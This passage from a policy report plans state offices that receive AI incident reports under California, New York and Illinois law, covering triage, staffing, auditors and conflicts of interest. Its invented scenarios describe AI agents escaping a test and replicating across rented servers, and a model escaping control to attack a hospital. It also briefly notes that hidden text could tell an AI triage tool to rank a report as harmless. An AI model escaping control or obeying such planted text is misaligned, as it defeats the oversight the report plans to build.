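| 4. Unconfirmed | The report is too vague to assess or seems to fall outside the law | Ask for more, refer it elsewhere or close it | Intake officer | First look in 1 working day; decision in 20 |

Staff should set a report's level by how bad the event would be if the report were true. Doubts about whether it is true should affect what they do next. For example, if a report of a continuing attack on a hospital seems unlikely to be true, staff should still make a phone call within the hour, but not issue a statewide alert.

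Any staff member can raise a report's level, but lowering it from 1 or 2 requires a second person's agreement. If a time limit passes without a decision, the file goes to the next official up. To close a file, staff record the reason and what new fact would reopen it.

The first question on the form should be whether the danger is continuing. A "yes" should trigger a call to the duty officer, because nobody will be watching the portal overnight. Cal OES already runs the California State Warning Center, which operates around the clock and could take these calls. DIGIT has no such centre, but New York's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services is helping to implement the RAISE Act, as WRFA reports, and could take DIGIT's calls.

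### Three invented reports

Suppose a member of the public writes to Cal OES: "An AI got into the computers at my hospital and they are covering it up." She names the city but no model, and leaves an email address. The intake officer puts the report at Level 4, but because the event would be serious if true, he asks her for details, searches the open files for others from that city, and phones the two hospitals there. One says it took its scheduling system offline that week for a planned upgrade. She never replies, and on the eighth day he closes the file but keeps it searchable. If a developer reports a month later that its agent broke into one of those hospitals, her complaint may show that the break-in began earlier than the developer thought.

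Suppose a developer reports at 3 pm on Wednesday that someone used a contractor's account to copy the weights of its best model. The theft has injured nobody, so it is not a critical safety incident under SB 53. Because the report is voluntary, the public-records exemption may not apply, so the head of the unit takes the sensitive details by phone and keeps the written file short. She puts the report at Level 2 because the thief could remove the model's safeguards. She has until 3 pm on Thursday to decide whom to warn. She warns the FBI first, unless the company has already called it. If the contractor also works for other developers, they need to know that its accounts are unsafe. SB 53 does not list private companies among the permitted recipients of reports, so she and the developer agree on a two-sentence warning that does not name the developer.

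At 11:10 pm on Saturday, a developer phones about AI agents that have escaped from a test. The agents are running on rented servers and starting new copies faster than the developer can delete them. The caller is not sure whether this meets the legal definition. The duty officer does not need to settle that yet and puts the call at Level 1. By 12:10 am he has alerted federal cybersecurity officials and the company that owns the servers and can switch them off. He then speaks to the developer every two hours until it confirms that the last copy has stopped. The unit head then agrees to lower the file to Level 2, and on Monday a reviewer starts on the legal question.

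The duty officer in this case can only ask for help, because California cannot order a shutdown. According to UA.News, the November recommendations would let state officials order one on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect before any court reviewed it, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would work. The duty officer's notes would then become evidence, so he should record what he learns and when he learns it.

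### How medical-device reporting fell behind

Medical device manufacturers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since 1984. Several reviews of that system describe problems that an AI office could easily repeat on a smaller scale.

The Government Accountability Office found in *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) that as reports increased, the FDA put deaths and injuries first and let a large backlog of malfunction reports build up. That priority was reasonable, but a malfunction that has hurt nobody can be the first sign of a fault that later causes injury. The triage table therefore sets a deadline for every level, including the lowest.

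The growing number of reports made this worse. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices* (2009) that the number of adverse event reports received each year had more than doubled between 2003 and 2007, to about 150,000. FDA staff did not consistently read new reports promptly. They also did not document their follow-up, so an outsider could not tell whether the FDA had investigated a report or ignored it.

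The inspector general also found that the FDA rarely acted when reports came in late. Many reports still do. *Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71 percent arrived within the required 30 days, and 9 percent arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. An agency that calculates the delay on every report can find such companies quickly, which is another reason to collect the date of discovery.

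A hospital, a patient and the manufacturer may all report the same medical device failure, and AI incidents will attract duplicate reports too. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, the agency might hear from the developer, the victim, an outside evaluator and 300 people who saw the news. At ten minutes each, the 300 public reports would take one person 50 hours to read, which is more than a working week. Staff should open one file per incident, attach every report to it and count incidents rather than reports in the yearly summary. They should still skim the duplicates, since one may be from a second victim.

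### One incident, several governments

Suppose a developer in San Francisco learns at 9 am on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its released models escaped the developer's control while doing internal coding work and broke into a hospital network in Lyon. The attack delayed treatment and seriously injured a patient. The developer sells the model in all three states and the EU, and has signed the Code of Practice.

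| Recipient | Report due | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| DIGIT | 4 March | Other government bodies |
| Illinois emergency management agency and Attorney General | 4 March | The governor, legislators, federal officials and other state agencies |
| AI Office | 6 March, as a serious cybersecurity breach | National authorities in the EU; foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement |
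| Cal OES | 16 March | The governor, legislators, federal officials and "appropriate state agencies" |

The developer could write one full account in the EU's format and add the two American items. The agencies would then have the same facts, but might not be free to discuss them with each other. DIGIT could send its copy to Cal OES on 4 March, twelve days before the deadline for Cal OES to receive one. It is less clear whether Cal OES could send its reports to DIGIT, because "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California's own. The same question affects the confidential platform that Narayan proposes, since California would have to be able to put reports on it as well as read them.

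The simplest fix is a box on each form that the developer can tick to let the agency share the report with other named governments. Most companies would have little reason to refuse when they are sending those governments the same report. The agencies should also use a single reference number for each incident and choose one agency to lead the questioning, so that the developer's security team doesn't spend the first week answering each agency separately.

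### Accepting a federal report instead

All three state laws can also avoid duplication by accepting compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own reporting duty. In California, Cal OES would first designate a federal document by regulation. The document must have reporting standards substantially equivalent to California's and be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer would then declare to Cal OES that it wanted to use the document. The arrangement would end if the developer withdrew its declaration or Cal OES revoked the regulation, which it must do once the federal document no longer qualifies.

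New York's version is almost the same, apart from the copies that developers must send to DIGIT. But the two states compare the federal standard with different deadlines. If a federal rule required reports within five days, California could accept it as stricter than its own 15-day deadline. New York would have difficulty calling five days substantially equivalent to its 72 hours. A developer might then report to the federal government and New York but not to California.

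Under the law, Cal OES "may" designate a federal standard, so it can avoid being left out by waiting until the federal agency agrees in writing to forward reports about California developers. For now it has little to designate. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) noted in September that no federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents, which leaves only voluntary guidance.

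### The OECD format

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has proposed a format for comparing incidents across countries. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, on matters such as the type and severity of harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. The format can also be used to report hazards, which could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

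The OECD's format is voluntary and covers every kind of AI system, so completing it would not necessarily satisfy any state's reporting duty. It would also be a poor first report, because its 29 questions are too many for a security team to answer during an emergency, and few would help a duty officer decide whom to call.

Agency staff could instead fill it in when they close a file. Coding each incident might take half an hour, and agencies in different countries could then exchange the results without sharing the original reports. For the hospital attack, staff might record a cyberattack by an AI agent, one serious injury and a disrupted health service. They would still need to check each entry before sharing it, since anyone who had read about the attack in the news could identify the company responsible.

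## Staffing technical oversight

Even a small office needs people to receive reports, assess technical evidence, answer calls at night and manage the office. California has funded two positions at Cal OES for all its work on SB 53. Two people could probably keep up with the reading in a quiet year, but they are unlikely to have every skill the work requires, and one serious investigation would overwhelm them.

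### What California and New York have budgeted

According to the California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026), the final budget agreement for 2026-27 approved in full the governor's SB 53 requests for Cal OES and the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General runs. Cal OES gets $618,000 for two positions, and the Department of Justice gets $2.2 million for eight. The funding continues in later years, though the Department of Justice's amount falls slightly to $2.1 million. The committee published its report on 27 June, two days before the planned vote, and further budget bills were possible in August, so these figures may have changed.

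According to the committee's entry for Cal OES, the $618,000 pays for a way to report incidents and a confidential way to submit internal-use summaries. The entry also mentions the yearly report to legislators, but not testing models, investigating incidents or keeping a technical expert on call. SB 53 accounts for about one in a thousand of Cal OES's 1,914 positions.

Cal OES could draw on a related project. In March, the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee recorded that the governor had also requested two positions there to write a "playbook" for sharing information between AI companies and cybersecurity teams. The final budget gives that project $717,000 in its first year and $463,000 in its second. If Cal OES trained all four people to handle SB 53 reports, they could cover for one another during holidays and emergencies.

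The Department of Justice gets eight positions for SB 53, and Cal OES gets two. In the same budget, the department asked for two lawyers and a secretary to pursue illegal online gambling. They would handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, with help from outside software and financial experts. At that rate, eight positions could handle roughly three to five cases at once, which is plenty for a law that covers a handful of developers. But the lawyers need someone to tell them which incidents deserve a closer look, and much of that work falls to the two people at Cal OES.

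New York is spending $10.4 million on computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua. That is about 17 times Cal OES's budget for SB 53 and nearly four times what California is spending at both agencies together. Some of New York's money will go toward systems the state has to build only once. If half went toward systems and each employee cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the rest would pay for about 20 people.

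The New York State Department of Financial Services plans to hire a team of AI experts, analysts and project managers, according to its job posting *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*. Two assistant directors would report to the deputy director, one managing the AI experts and policy staff and the other managing systems, budgets and contractors.

All three posts are managerial, and none of the advertisements asks for experience building or testing AI models. The deputy director needs ten years of relevant work, including three in roles "involving technology". These requirements are reasonable for managers, but the quality of DIGIT's technical judgement will therefore depend on the experts who work under them.

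### How the larger AI bodies compare

The AI bodies that legislators often look to in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the US federal government are only a loose guide to whether two positions are enough, because they do different work. The UK AI Security Institute tests models and does its own research, but cannot compel companies to do anything. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under voluntary agreements and develops technical guidelines. The EU AI Office has legal powers over developers, but also promotes AI development in Europe and coordinates national regulators.

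The figures for these three bodies come from their public statements and job advertisements, mostly from 2024 and 2025. They show the rough scale of each body and may have changed since.

| Body | Staff | Money | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, for SB 53 | 2 positions | $618,000 a year | State civil service scales |
| New York, for the RAISE Act | Final number not announced | $10.4 million for systems and staff | $127,507 to $160,911 for assistant directors |
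| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | Part of the Commission's budget | EU scales, starting at roughly €50,000 for contract specialists |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | £65,000 to £145,000 for technical staff (2025) |
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | Up to $10 million (2024) | Federal scales, with a ceiling of about $197,000 (2026) |

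Cal OES needs staff who can read the British institute's test results and recognise when a company's own tests were weaker. As a state office that reads reports, it does not need a hundred researchers. If it tried to copy the institute, it would spend most of its money on tests that the institute already runs.

### The skills an office needs

An office does not need a full-time employee for every kind of expertise. It may need a biologist for one week a year, while someone who understands model evaluation will have work almost every day.

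| Expertise | What the person does | Where to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Judges whether a company's tests could have found the danger that the company says is absent | In the office |
| Cybersecurity | Works out from logs how a model got into a system and what the victim must fix | One person in the office; outside specialists for detailed forensic work |
| Biology | Judges how much a model's advice would help someone make a dangerous pathogen | A laboratory with security-cleared staff, under a standing agreement |
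| Incident investigation | Builds a timeline, secures evidence, questions engineers and tests their explanations | In the office |
| Law | Applies the reporting test, protects confidential material and prepares referrals | In the office, with advice from the Attorney General |
| Data analysis | Compares figures across companies and quarters, and finds late or duplicate reports | In the office, possibly part-time |

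Model evaluation is the hardest of these to do without. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed every test of breaking into a corporate network. An evaluator would ask how many attempts the model had, whether it could use the same tools as a real attacker, and whether the developer had first trained it to refuse such requests. The last question matters because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to. A reader without this background might accept the result because the report looks thorough.

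The office can buy analysis from outside, but its own staff must decide whether an event is reportable, whether to warn someone, whether to accept a company's explanation and whether to refer the file to the Attorney General. Outside specialists have no authority to make these decisions, and they may go on to work for the company under review.

Staff also need enough knowledge to supervise the specialist. Britain's nuclear regulator expects the operators it licenses to be "intelligent customers", able to specify the work they buy, oversee it and judge the result. The same idea applies to an office that hires contractors to help enforce AI safety law. For example, a contractor might conclude that a company had fixed the flaw behind an escape after testing only the released model, and not the more capable internal one that escaped. Someone in the office should notice that. Staff need the same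 knowledge where a law requires private auditors.

### A workload estimate

No state has published enough data to show how much work these laws create, so the estimate below uses invented but plausible assumptions. An agency should replace them with its own figures after a few months.

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | 7 developers, 4 summaries each, 40 hours per summary | 1,120 |
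| Incident reports from developers | 20 reports, 60 hours each | 1,200 |
| Reports from the public | 500 reports, half an hour each | 250 |
| Annual report | | 300 |
| Guidance and companies' questions | | 400 |
| Total | | 3,270 |

A full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year after holidays, sick leave and training. At that rate, 3,270 hours of work requires 1.9 employees, so on these assumptions California's two positions are just enough. One major investigation of 1,500 hours raises the total to 4,770 hours, or 2.8 employees. Those 1,500 hours might consist of 500 each for two technical investigators, 250 for a security specialist, 150 for a lawyer and 100 for the person in charge.

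Some of the assumptions matter much more than others:

| Change to the estimate | Extra hours | Extra people |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance takes twice as long | 400 | 0.2 |
| Each summary takes 80 hours to review | 1,120 | 0.7 |
| Companies also report 60 near misses, at three working days each | 1,350 | 0.8 |
| The public sends 5,000 reports | 2,250 | 1.3 |
| Two more major investigations | 3,000 | 1.8 |
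| The office staffs its own desk day and night | 8,760 | 5.2 |

Keeping one person at a desk around the clock all year takes more employees than all of an AI office's other work combined. The office should instead have an existing emergency centre answer the phone and keep a technical employee on call at home. This is still hard on a small unit, because two employees would each be on call for 26 weeks a year, and even five would each be on call for ten or eleven.

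The desk affects the estimate most, followed by the number of major investigations and the time spent on each report. The time per report is partly the agency's choice. If staff spent the full 60 hours on each of the 60 near misses, the agency would need 2.1 more people rather than 0.8. A head of unit who is short of staff will therefore be tempted to review files less carefully, and nobody outside the office would notice.

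The total could also be lower. Under California's narrow definition, companies might send only three incident reports in a year, and the work would then take 2,250 hours, or 1.3 people. It would be a mistake for legislators to cut positions solely because of one year with few reports, since the number partly reflects how companies read the law.

A yearly average also doesn't show the workload in the busiest weeks. Seven summaries arriving together at the end of a quarter would take 280 hours, or nearly four weeks' work for two people. If a serious incident happened in the same month and had to be investigated within ten weeks, the investigation would need four full-time people. Cal OES would have to borrow them, and it should arrange this with their employers in advance because it could not negotiate contracts and complete security checks during an emergency.

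A staff of five seems a sensible minimum for an office with Cal OES's duties: two people who understand model evaluation, a security investigator, a lawyer, and an analyst who also handles intake. One of the five would lead the unit. At $275,000 a position, roughly what California is paying at the Department of Justice, they would cost about $1.4 million a year, a little over twice the present budget. Together they would have 8,500 working hours a year, enough for the original workload and three major investigations. In a year without an investigation, they could read companies' published safety frameworks closely and check them for changes, work that the estimate doesn't include.

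### Pay and hiring

In 2025 frontier developers' advertisements commonly offered research engineers salaries of more than $300,000 a year, before shares. New York offers its two assistant directors between $127,507 and $160,911, plus $4,000 for working in or near New York City, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' advertisements *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026) and *Assistant Director for Operations, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026). An engineer who moved from a developer into either job would probably lose her shares and about half her salary.

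The same department offers more for a senior cybersecurity post. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Deputy Superintendent for Cybersecurity Intelligence* (2026), advertised in August, lists a salary of $172,787 to $213,995, so the minimum is nearly $12,000 above the maximum for the AI posts. Some of the difference reflects the job's greater seniority. But all of these posts are outside New York's standard salary grades, so the state is probably legally free to pay its AI experts more if the budget allows.

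The UK's AI Security Institute offers a useful model of a special pay scale. Its technical staff get ordinary civil service pay for their grade plus an allowance for technical talent. In 2025 a junior technical employee could earn £65,000 to £75,000, of which only £35,720 was base salary. The allowance let the institute compete for engineers without raising pay for other officials at the same grade. The institute still paid much less than AI companies, but it recruited its chief scientist from Google DeepMind and its chief technology officer from OpenAI. Some people will accept lower pay for interesting work in the public interest if they can afford to.

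New York may lose as many candidates to other hiring rules as to pay. DFS does not sponsor work visas, which excludes many of the foreign engineers on whom AI companies rely. The official who appoints the assistant directors can dismiss them at any time, and the policy post is temporary. On the other hand, DFS can hire for these posts without a competitive civil service examination, and it accepts a doctorate in place of seven of the ten required years of experience. This suits machine learning, where a strong candidate may be under 30.

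Hiring is also slow. Applications for the assistant director posts closed on 17 September, and the governor's appointments office and the state's budget division must both approve whoever DFS chooses. If the interviews and approvals took two months and the successful candidates had to give a month's notice, they would start in mid-December, two weeks before the law takes effect.

DFS has expanded specialist teams before. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, told legislators that the department had tripled its virtual currency team while she led that work, and had increased the staff of its insurance fraud bureau by 28 percent in six months. She was DFS's acting superintendent and was defending its budget, so she had reason to choose flattering examples, but they are still good evidence that DFS can create and fill posts. Hiring for AI oversight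 may be harder, because few people have investigated an AI agent that escaped from a test, whereas banks and law firms employ many people who could supervise a cryptocurrency company.

Keeping staff may be as hard as finding them. PEF's *Department of Financial Services* (2025), an analysis by a union of state employees, reports that DFS had 1,441 employees and expected to lose 194 in a year, about 13 percent. An AI team would probably lose people faster, because the companies it regulates will want to hire them. Each departure would also matter more than in the wider department, because a two-person unit would lose half its staff and perhaps all of its knowledge of one company's earlier summaries. A second person should therefore read every file.

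California has another reason to hire quickly. State budget documents propose eliminating 6,002 vacant positions across the government, saving $487 million a year. A budget official could see an unfilled AI post as an easy saving, even if it was vacant because the salary was too low to attract anyone.

### Borrowing experts

An office can temporarily borrow staff from another employer, an arrangement called a secondment. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows federal agencies to lend employees to state governments for up to two years, extendable to four, while the employees keep their federal jobs. A California office could use it to borrow an evaluator from CAISI or an investigator from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, if the lending agency agreed.

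Federal agencies may soon have fewer people to lend. The administration's 2027 budget proposal would cut around $707 million from CISA and also reduce NIST's funding, though Congress is expected to change the plan significantly, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026). If the cuts go ahead, state agencies will find it harder to borrow federal experts but easier to hire them. An experienced investigator laid off from CISA would have the skills Cal OES needs, and would take a smaller pay cut to work there than an engineer from OpenAI would.

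Universities are a steadier source of experts. A professor who spends one day a week on incident reports provides about 340 hours a year and keeps up with new research. The arrangement works well for biology and for difficult questions about model behaviour, but badly in emergencies because the professor may be teaching. Some laboratories also receive money or computing power from the developers they would assess, so a university agreement should require each expert to declare such support before opening a file.

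Fellowships bring in younger scientists for a year or two. The California Council on Science and Technology already offers people with doctorates one-year placements in the state's government. An office that hosted two of these fellows at a time would get capable analysts and a chance to assess them before hiring. But a fellow spends the first few months learning the work, so an office that relied on fellows would always have inexperienced staff.

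An office that reads confidential reports should pay its fellows from its own budget. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, was financing fellowships that placed AI staff in Congress and federal agencies, and critics objected that a donor with strong views was shaping policy. If the office cannot pay its fellows itself, it should publicly name the funder and give the funder no say in choosing the fellows or their work.

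Two or more states could also hire experts jointly. New York, California and Illinois each need perhaps 60 hours of a biologist's time a year, which is too little to justify keeping one available. A joint contract with one laboratory would be cheaper and would make the states less likely to reach different conclusions about the same model. They would first have to resolve the limits on sharing confidential reports, at least for the files the laboratory needed to see.

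### Using AI tools to read reports

AI tools could do some of the reading. They can group duplicate reports, translate foreign documents and list changes from one quarterly summary to the next. DFS adopted its first policy on staff use of AI at the end of 2025, and Asrow told legislators that the policy covers supervision and investigations and includes data protection safeguards. California is expanding a shared AI assistant for state departments, and the California Department of Technology's *Poppy* (2026) budget proposal requests $1 million for it.

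In the workload estimate, reading public reports takes 250 hours, so a tool that halved that time would save 125 hours, or 7 percent of one employee's year. Tools would help more in a major investigation, where staff may have to search hundreds of thousands of log entries for the few that explain what happened.

The rule against pasting reports into commercial AI systems should also cover a shared assistant such as Poppy if it runs on a developer's model. Before anyone enters a confidential report, the office should find out which model Poppy uses and where it stores the text staff enter. Running an open-weight model on the agency's own computers would avoid sending the text to a developer, though the model might be less capable.

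Someone could also hide text in a report that instructs the AI tool to rank the report as harmless, so staff should never let a tool close a file or lower its priority. They can measure how much the tool misses by reading a random sample of the reports it ranked lowest. With 500 public reports a year, a sample of ten each month would take about five hours, and finding one serious report among them would be enough reason to stop using the tool for ranking.

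### Moves between government and industry

The people who understand frontier AI best mostly work for the developers, have worked for them or could easily do so. The contributor list in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide to implementing SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, shows how small the field is. Six of the 18 writers and advisers had changed jobs by the time the guide came out in November 2026. One went to Cal OES, one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI, two to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and one to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation.

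Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, joined Anthropic. He co-led the expert group whose report shaped SB 53, so Anthropic now employs one of the people who best understand what the law was meant to do. Dean Ball, who was on the guide's advisory group, joined OpenAI.

None of this is evidence of wrongdoing. According to the notes, both men finished their work on the guide before they moved, and disclosing the moves was good practice. But the notes include no dates, so readers cannot tell whether either man was discussing a job with a developer while advising on how strictly California should treat developers. An agency should ask its own staff and advisers for those dates.

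There is a strong case for letting staff move between industry and the agencies that regulate it. An engineer who has run a developer's safety tests knows where companies cut corners. Someone who leaves an agency for a company can explain to its managers why a vague report will cause them trouble. A strict ban on later employment would also deter good candidates, since few people in their thirties would accept a government salary if doing so barred them from most jobs in their field. Marc Gilman, who runs New York's RAISE team, was previously general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, which sells security and compliance software. That experience should help him recognise when a company is complying only on paper.

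Evidence from other regulators is mixed on whether the prospect of a company job makes officials lenient. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that US Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later left for private practice had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The results may differ because lawyers build their reputations by winning cases in public, while few people outside the patent office notice when an examiner is generous. Staff who review confidential AI reports would also work largely out of public view, so the agency has good reason to worry that they will be lenient toward companies that might hire them.

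State ethics laws already provide some protection. California bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect a company they are negotiating a job with, and bars many of them from lobbying their old agency for pay for a year after they leave. New York's equivalent lobbying ban lasts two years, and the state permanently bars former officials from working on matters they handled personally. None of these rules stops a reviewer from joining a developer immediately after leaving the agency.

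For most regulators that gap is tolerable. It is more serious here because the reviewer may have spent a year reading confidential summaries from every leading developer, including how far each has automated its own research. She would remain bound to keep those secrets, but she could not forget them when her new employer asked which line of research to pursue. California voids most contracts that stop people from taking a new job, so a compulsory gap between the two jobs would probably need legislation. The agency can adopt other safeguards itself:

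- Before they start, staff declare any shares, options or recent pay from a developer, and they update the declaration every year.
- Nobody reviews reports from a company that employed them in the past two years or in which they hold shares.
- An employee who begins talking to any developer about a job tells the head of the unit that day, and loses access to all developers' summaries until the talks end.
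- Fellows, contractors and university experts follow the same rules as employees.

Shares are the hardest of these conflicts of interest to handle. A recruit from a privately held developer may own shares worth many times her new salary and have no way to sell them. Requiring recruits to give up such shares would end most hiring from these companies, so the practical answer is to bar her from working on her former employer's files. With seven developers to oversee, she could still work on the other six, but she should also stay out of decisions about a close competitor if the outcome could affect the value of her shares.

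Rules that bar employees from reviewing a former employer's reports only work if someone else can review them. If both of Cal OES's SB 53 employees had come from the same developer, nobody in the unit could review that company's reports, and if only one had, the other would have no colleague to check the work.

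## Supervising outside auditors

A state office with a few employees can read a developer's reports, but it cannot test all of the developer's models. If a thorough audit of one large developer takes 3,000 hours, auditing seven every year would take 21,000 hours, the work of more than 12 full-time employees. Cal OES has only two positions for SB 53. A small agency can instead leave the testing to private auditors and supervise them.

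Supervision takes time too. The agency has to set criteria for a competent auditor, admit applicants who meet them, check that auditors stay independent, read their reports and remove poor performers. This estimate uses invented assumptions:

| Work | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting auditors | 10 applications, 80 hours each | 800 |
| Checking independence | 8 auditors, 30 hours each | 240 |
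| Reading audit reports | 7 reports, 80 hours each | 560 |
| Repeating some of the tests | 2 audits, 400 hours each | 800 |
| Investigating complaints | 3 complaints, 100 hours each | 300 |
| Total | | 2,700 |

That is about 1.6 employees, or an eighth of the work of the audits themselves. A busy agency will be tempted to skip the repeat tests because no law sets a deadline for them. Without these tests, though, the agency has little way to know whether the reports are accurate.

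### What the laws require

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. Under SB 315, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The emergency management agency and the Attorney General receive redacted reports, so their staff cannot tell whether a redacted paragraph describes a trade secret or a failed test. Staff should ask the developer to show them the full text in a supervised meeting.

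Legislators cut a similar audit requirement from SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed yearly checks of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) creates a state designation for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry of people and firms that audit AI systems for compliance with state law. The Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which oversees several of the state's administrative departments, runs both the designation and the registry.

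| | SB 813 | AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire an auditor? | No | No | Large developers must, every year |
| Who deals with the auditors or their reports? | GovOps | GovOps; the California Board of Accountancy investigates accountants | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who receives audit results? | Not specified | The audited company | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, in redacted form |
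| Date in the law | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Date in Newsom's order | 1 May 2027 | 1 December 2027 | |

SB 813 requires GovOps to consider whether an applicant has competent staff, sound methods and independence from the companies it assesses. An organization may accept market-rate fees from a company, but not fees that depend on the result. GovOps must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organization, taking into account factors such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and weak cybersecurity. But the law sets no deadline for GovOps to designate any organization.

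Each designated organization has to report yearly to GovOps and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding. The report does not have to include its findings about any model.

Under AB 1405, an auditor joins the registry by filing information about itself and paying a fee, without passing a test of competence. The law does set standards for the work. An auditor cannot review a system it helped design, must list in its report anything it could not examine, and must keep its evidence for ten years. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules on independence and reporting instead.

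Neither California law requires the auditor to send its report to the state. GovOps can obtain information from a registered auditor once someone alleges a violation, but a company that paid for a lenient audit is unlikely to complain. The auditor's employees are a better source of complaints, and AB 1405 protects them if they report misconduct.

Cal OES could also send GovOps any incident report that contradicts an audit Cal OES knows about. An incident that disproves a safety claim an auditor accepted is evidence about the auditor as well as the developer.

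### The dates and the money

California's Executive Order N-9-26 sets earlier deadlines for the work, by eight months for SB 813 and 13 months for AB 1405. GovOps must post its criteria and application requirements for verification organizations by 1 May 2027. By 1 December 2027 it must open the registry, set the fees and create a way to report misconduct. Registration still becomes compulsory for auditors on 1 January 2029, so it will be voluntary for 13 months. The next governor could cancel the order, which would restore the dates in the laws.

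The May deadline is tight because criteria that apply to every applicant probably need formal rulemaking, which can take about three months. GovOps would therefore have to publish a draft by about the start of February. Before then, it should hear from the working groups that SB 813 requires, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, but their employers would benefit from easy criteria, so GovOps should disclose who proposed each important change.

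GovOps's budget for this work is unclear because SB 813 came with no appropriation. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records GovOps's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, 8 to 16 times what Cal OES receives for SB 53. The registry covers audits of many kinds of AI system, which partly explains the difference.

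Fees can pay for the registry, but only after auditors register and legislators appropriate the money. If the registry cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors split that equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee might keep out the small nonprofits and university laboratories that know most about testing frontier models. GovOps may charge less than the full cost, and a fee based on audit revenue would be fairer.

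### The November panel's plan

Newsom's order also required GovOps to study changes to the law, with advice from national experts. GovOps was to consider whether large developers should have to host verification organizations in their laboratories, and whether those organizations should check that a model's emergency shutdown works. It was also to consider independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, under standards that a verification organization judged adequate, so auditors would have both approved and applied the standards.

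*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report that GovOps produced with four outside experts, would have the state set standards. According to UA.News, licensed verification organizations would turn those standards into testing procedures, get sufficient access to models and give state regulators unredacted findings. The Governor of California describes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Under SB 813, a developer can decline to hire an outside auditor.

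Besides the emergency shutdown power, the wider incident definition and the 48-hour deadline, the report proposes requiring developers to show that they can shut down their own models. Under its proposals, the state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters.

The panel is reviving an idea that legislators had just rejected. As of July 2026, SB 813 would have created a state commission to write a minimum compliance standard and a stricter advanced safety standard for audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards.

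It is also unclear which companies the new standards would cover. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI companies", while UA.News describes duties for major developers. Auditing seven developers each year might take a dozen skilled people, but auditing every company that builds an AI product would take thousands.

Saxena reports that Newsom's draft bill would require outside oversight of large developers. Safety advocates support Newsom's AI safety recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

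### Why auditors may be lenient

An auditor usually needs the goodwill of the company it audits. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" so that the labs will keep working with them.

An auditor can face pressure to please a company even if the company doesn't pay it. As of 2025, METR said it did not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still needed access to their models. It could investigate the Hugging Face attack from the inside only because OpenAI agreed. An auditor in that position can please a company without lying, by accepting a shorter testing period or describing a serious weakness as an "area for improvement".

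The prospect of a job with the audited company creates a similar pressure. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply to the company days later. GovOps can adopt additional independence standards, but if it restored the 12-month ban, a company could argue that legislators had deliberately removed it.

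The panel and the executive order raised several possible remedies:

| Remedy | How it could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences the state can revoke | A bad audit could cost the auditor its business | The state must detect the bad audit and have other auditors available |
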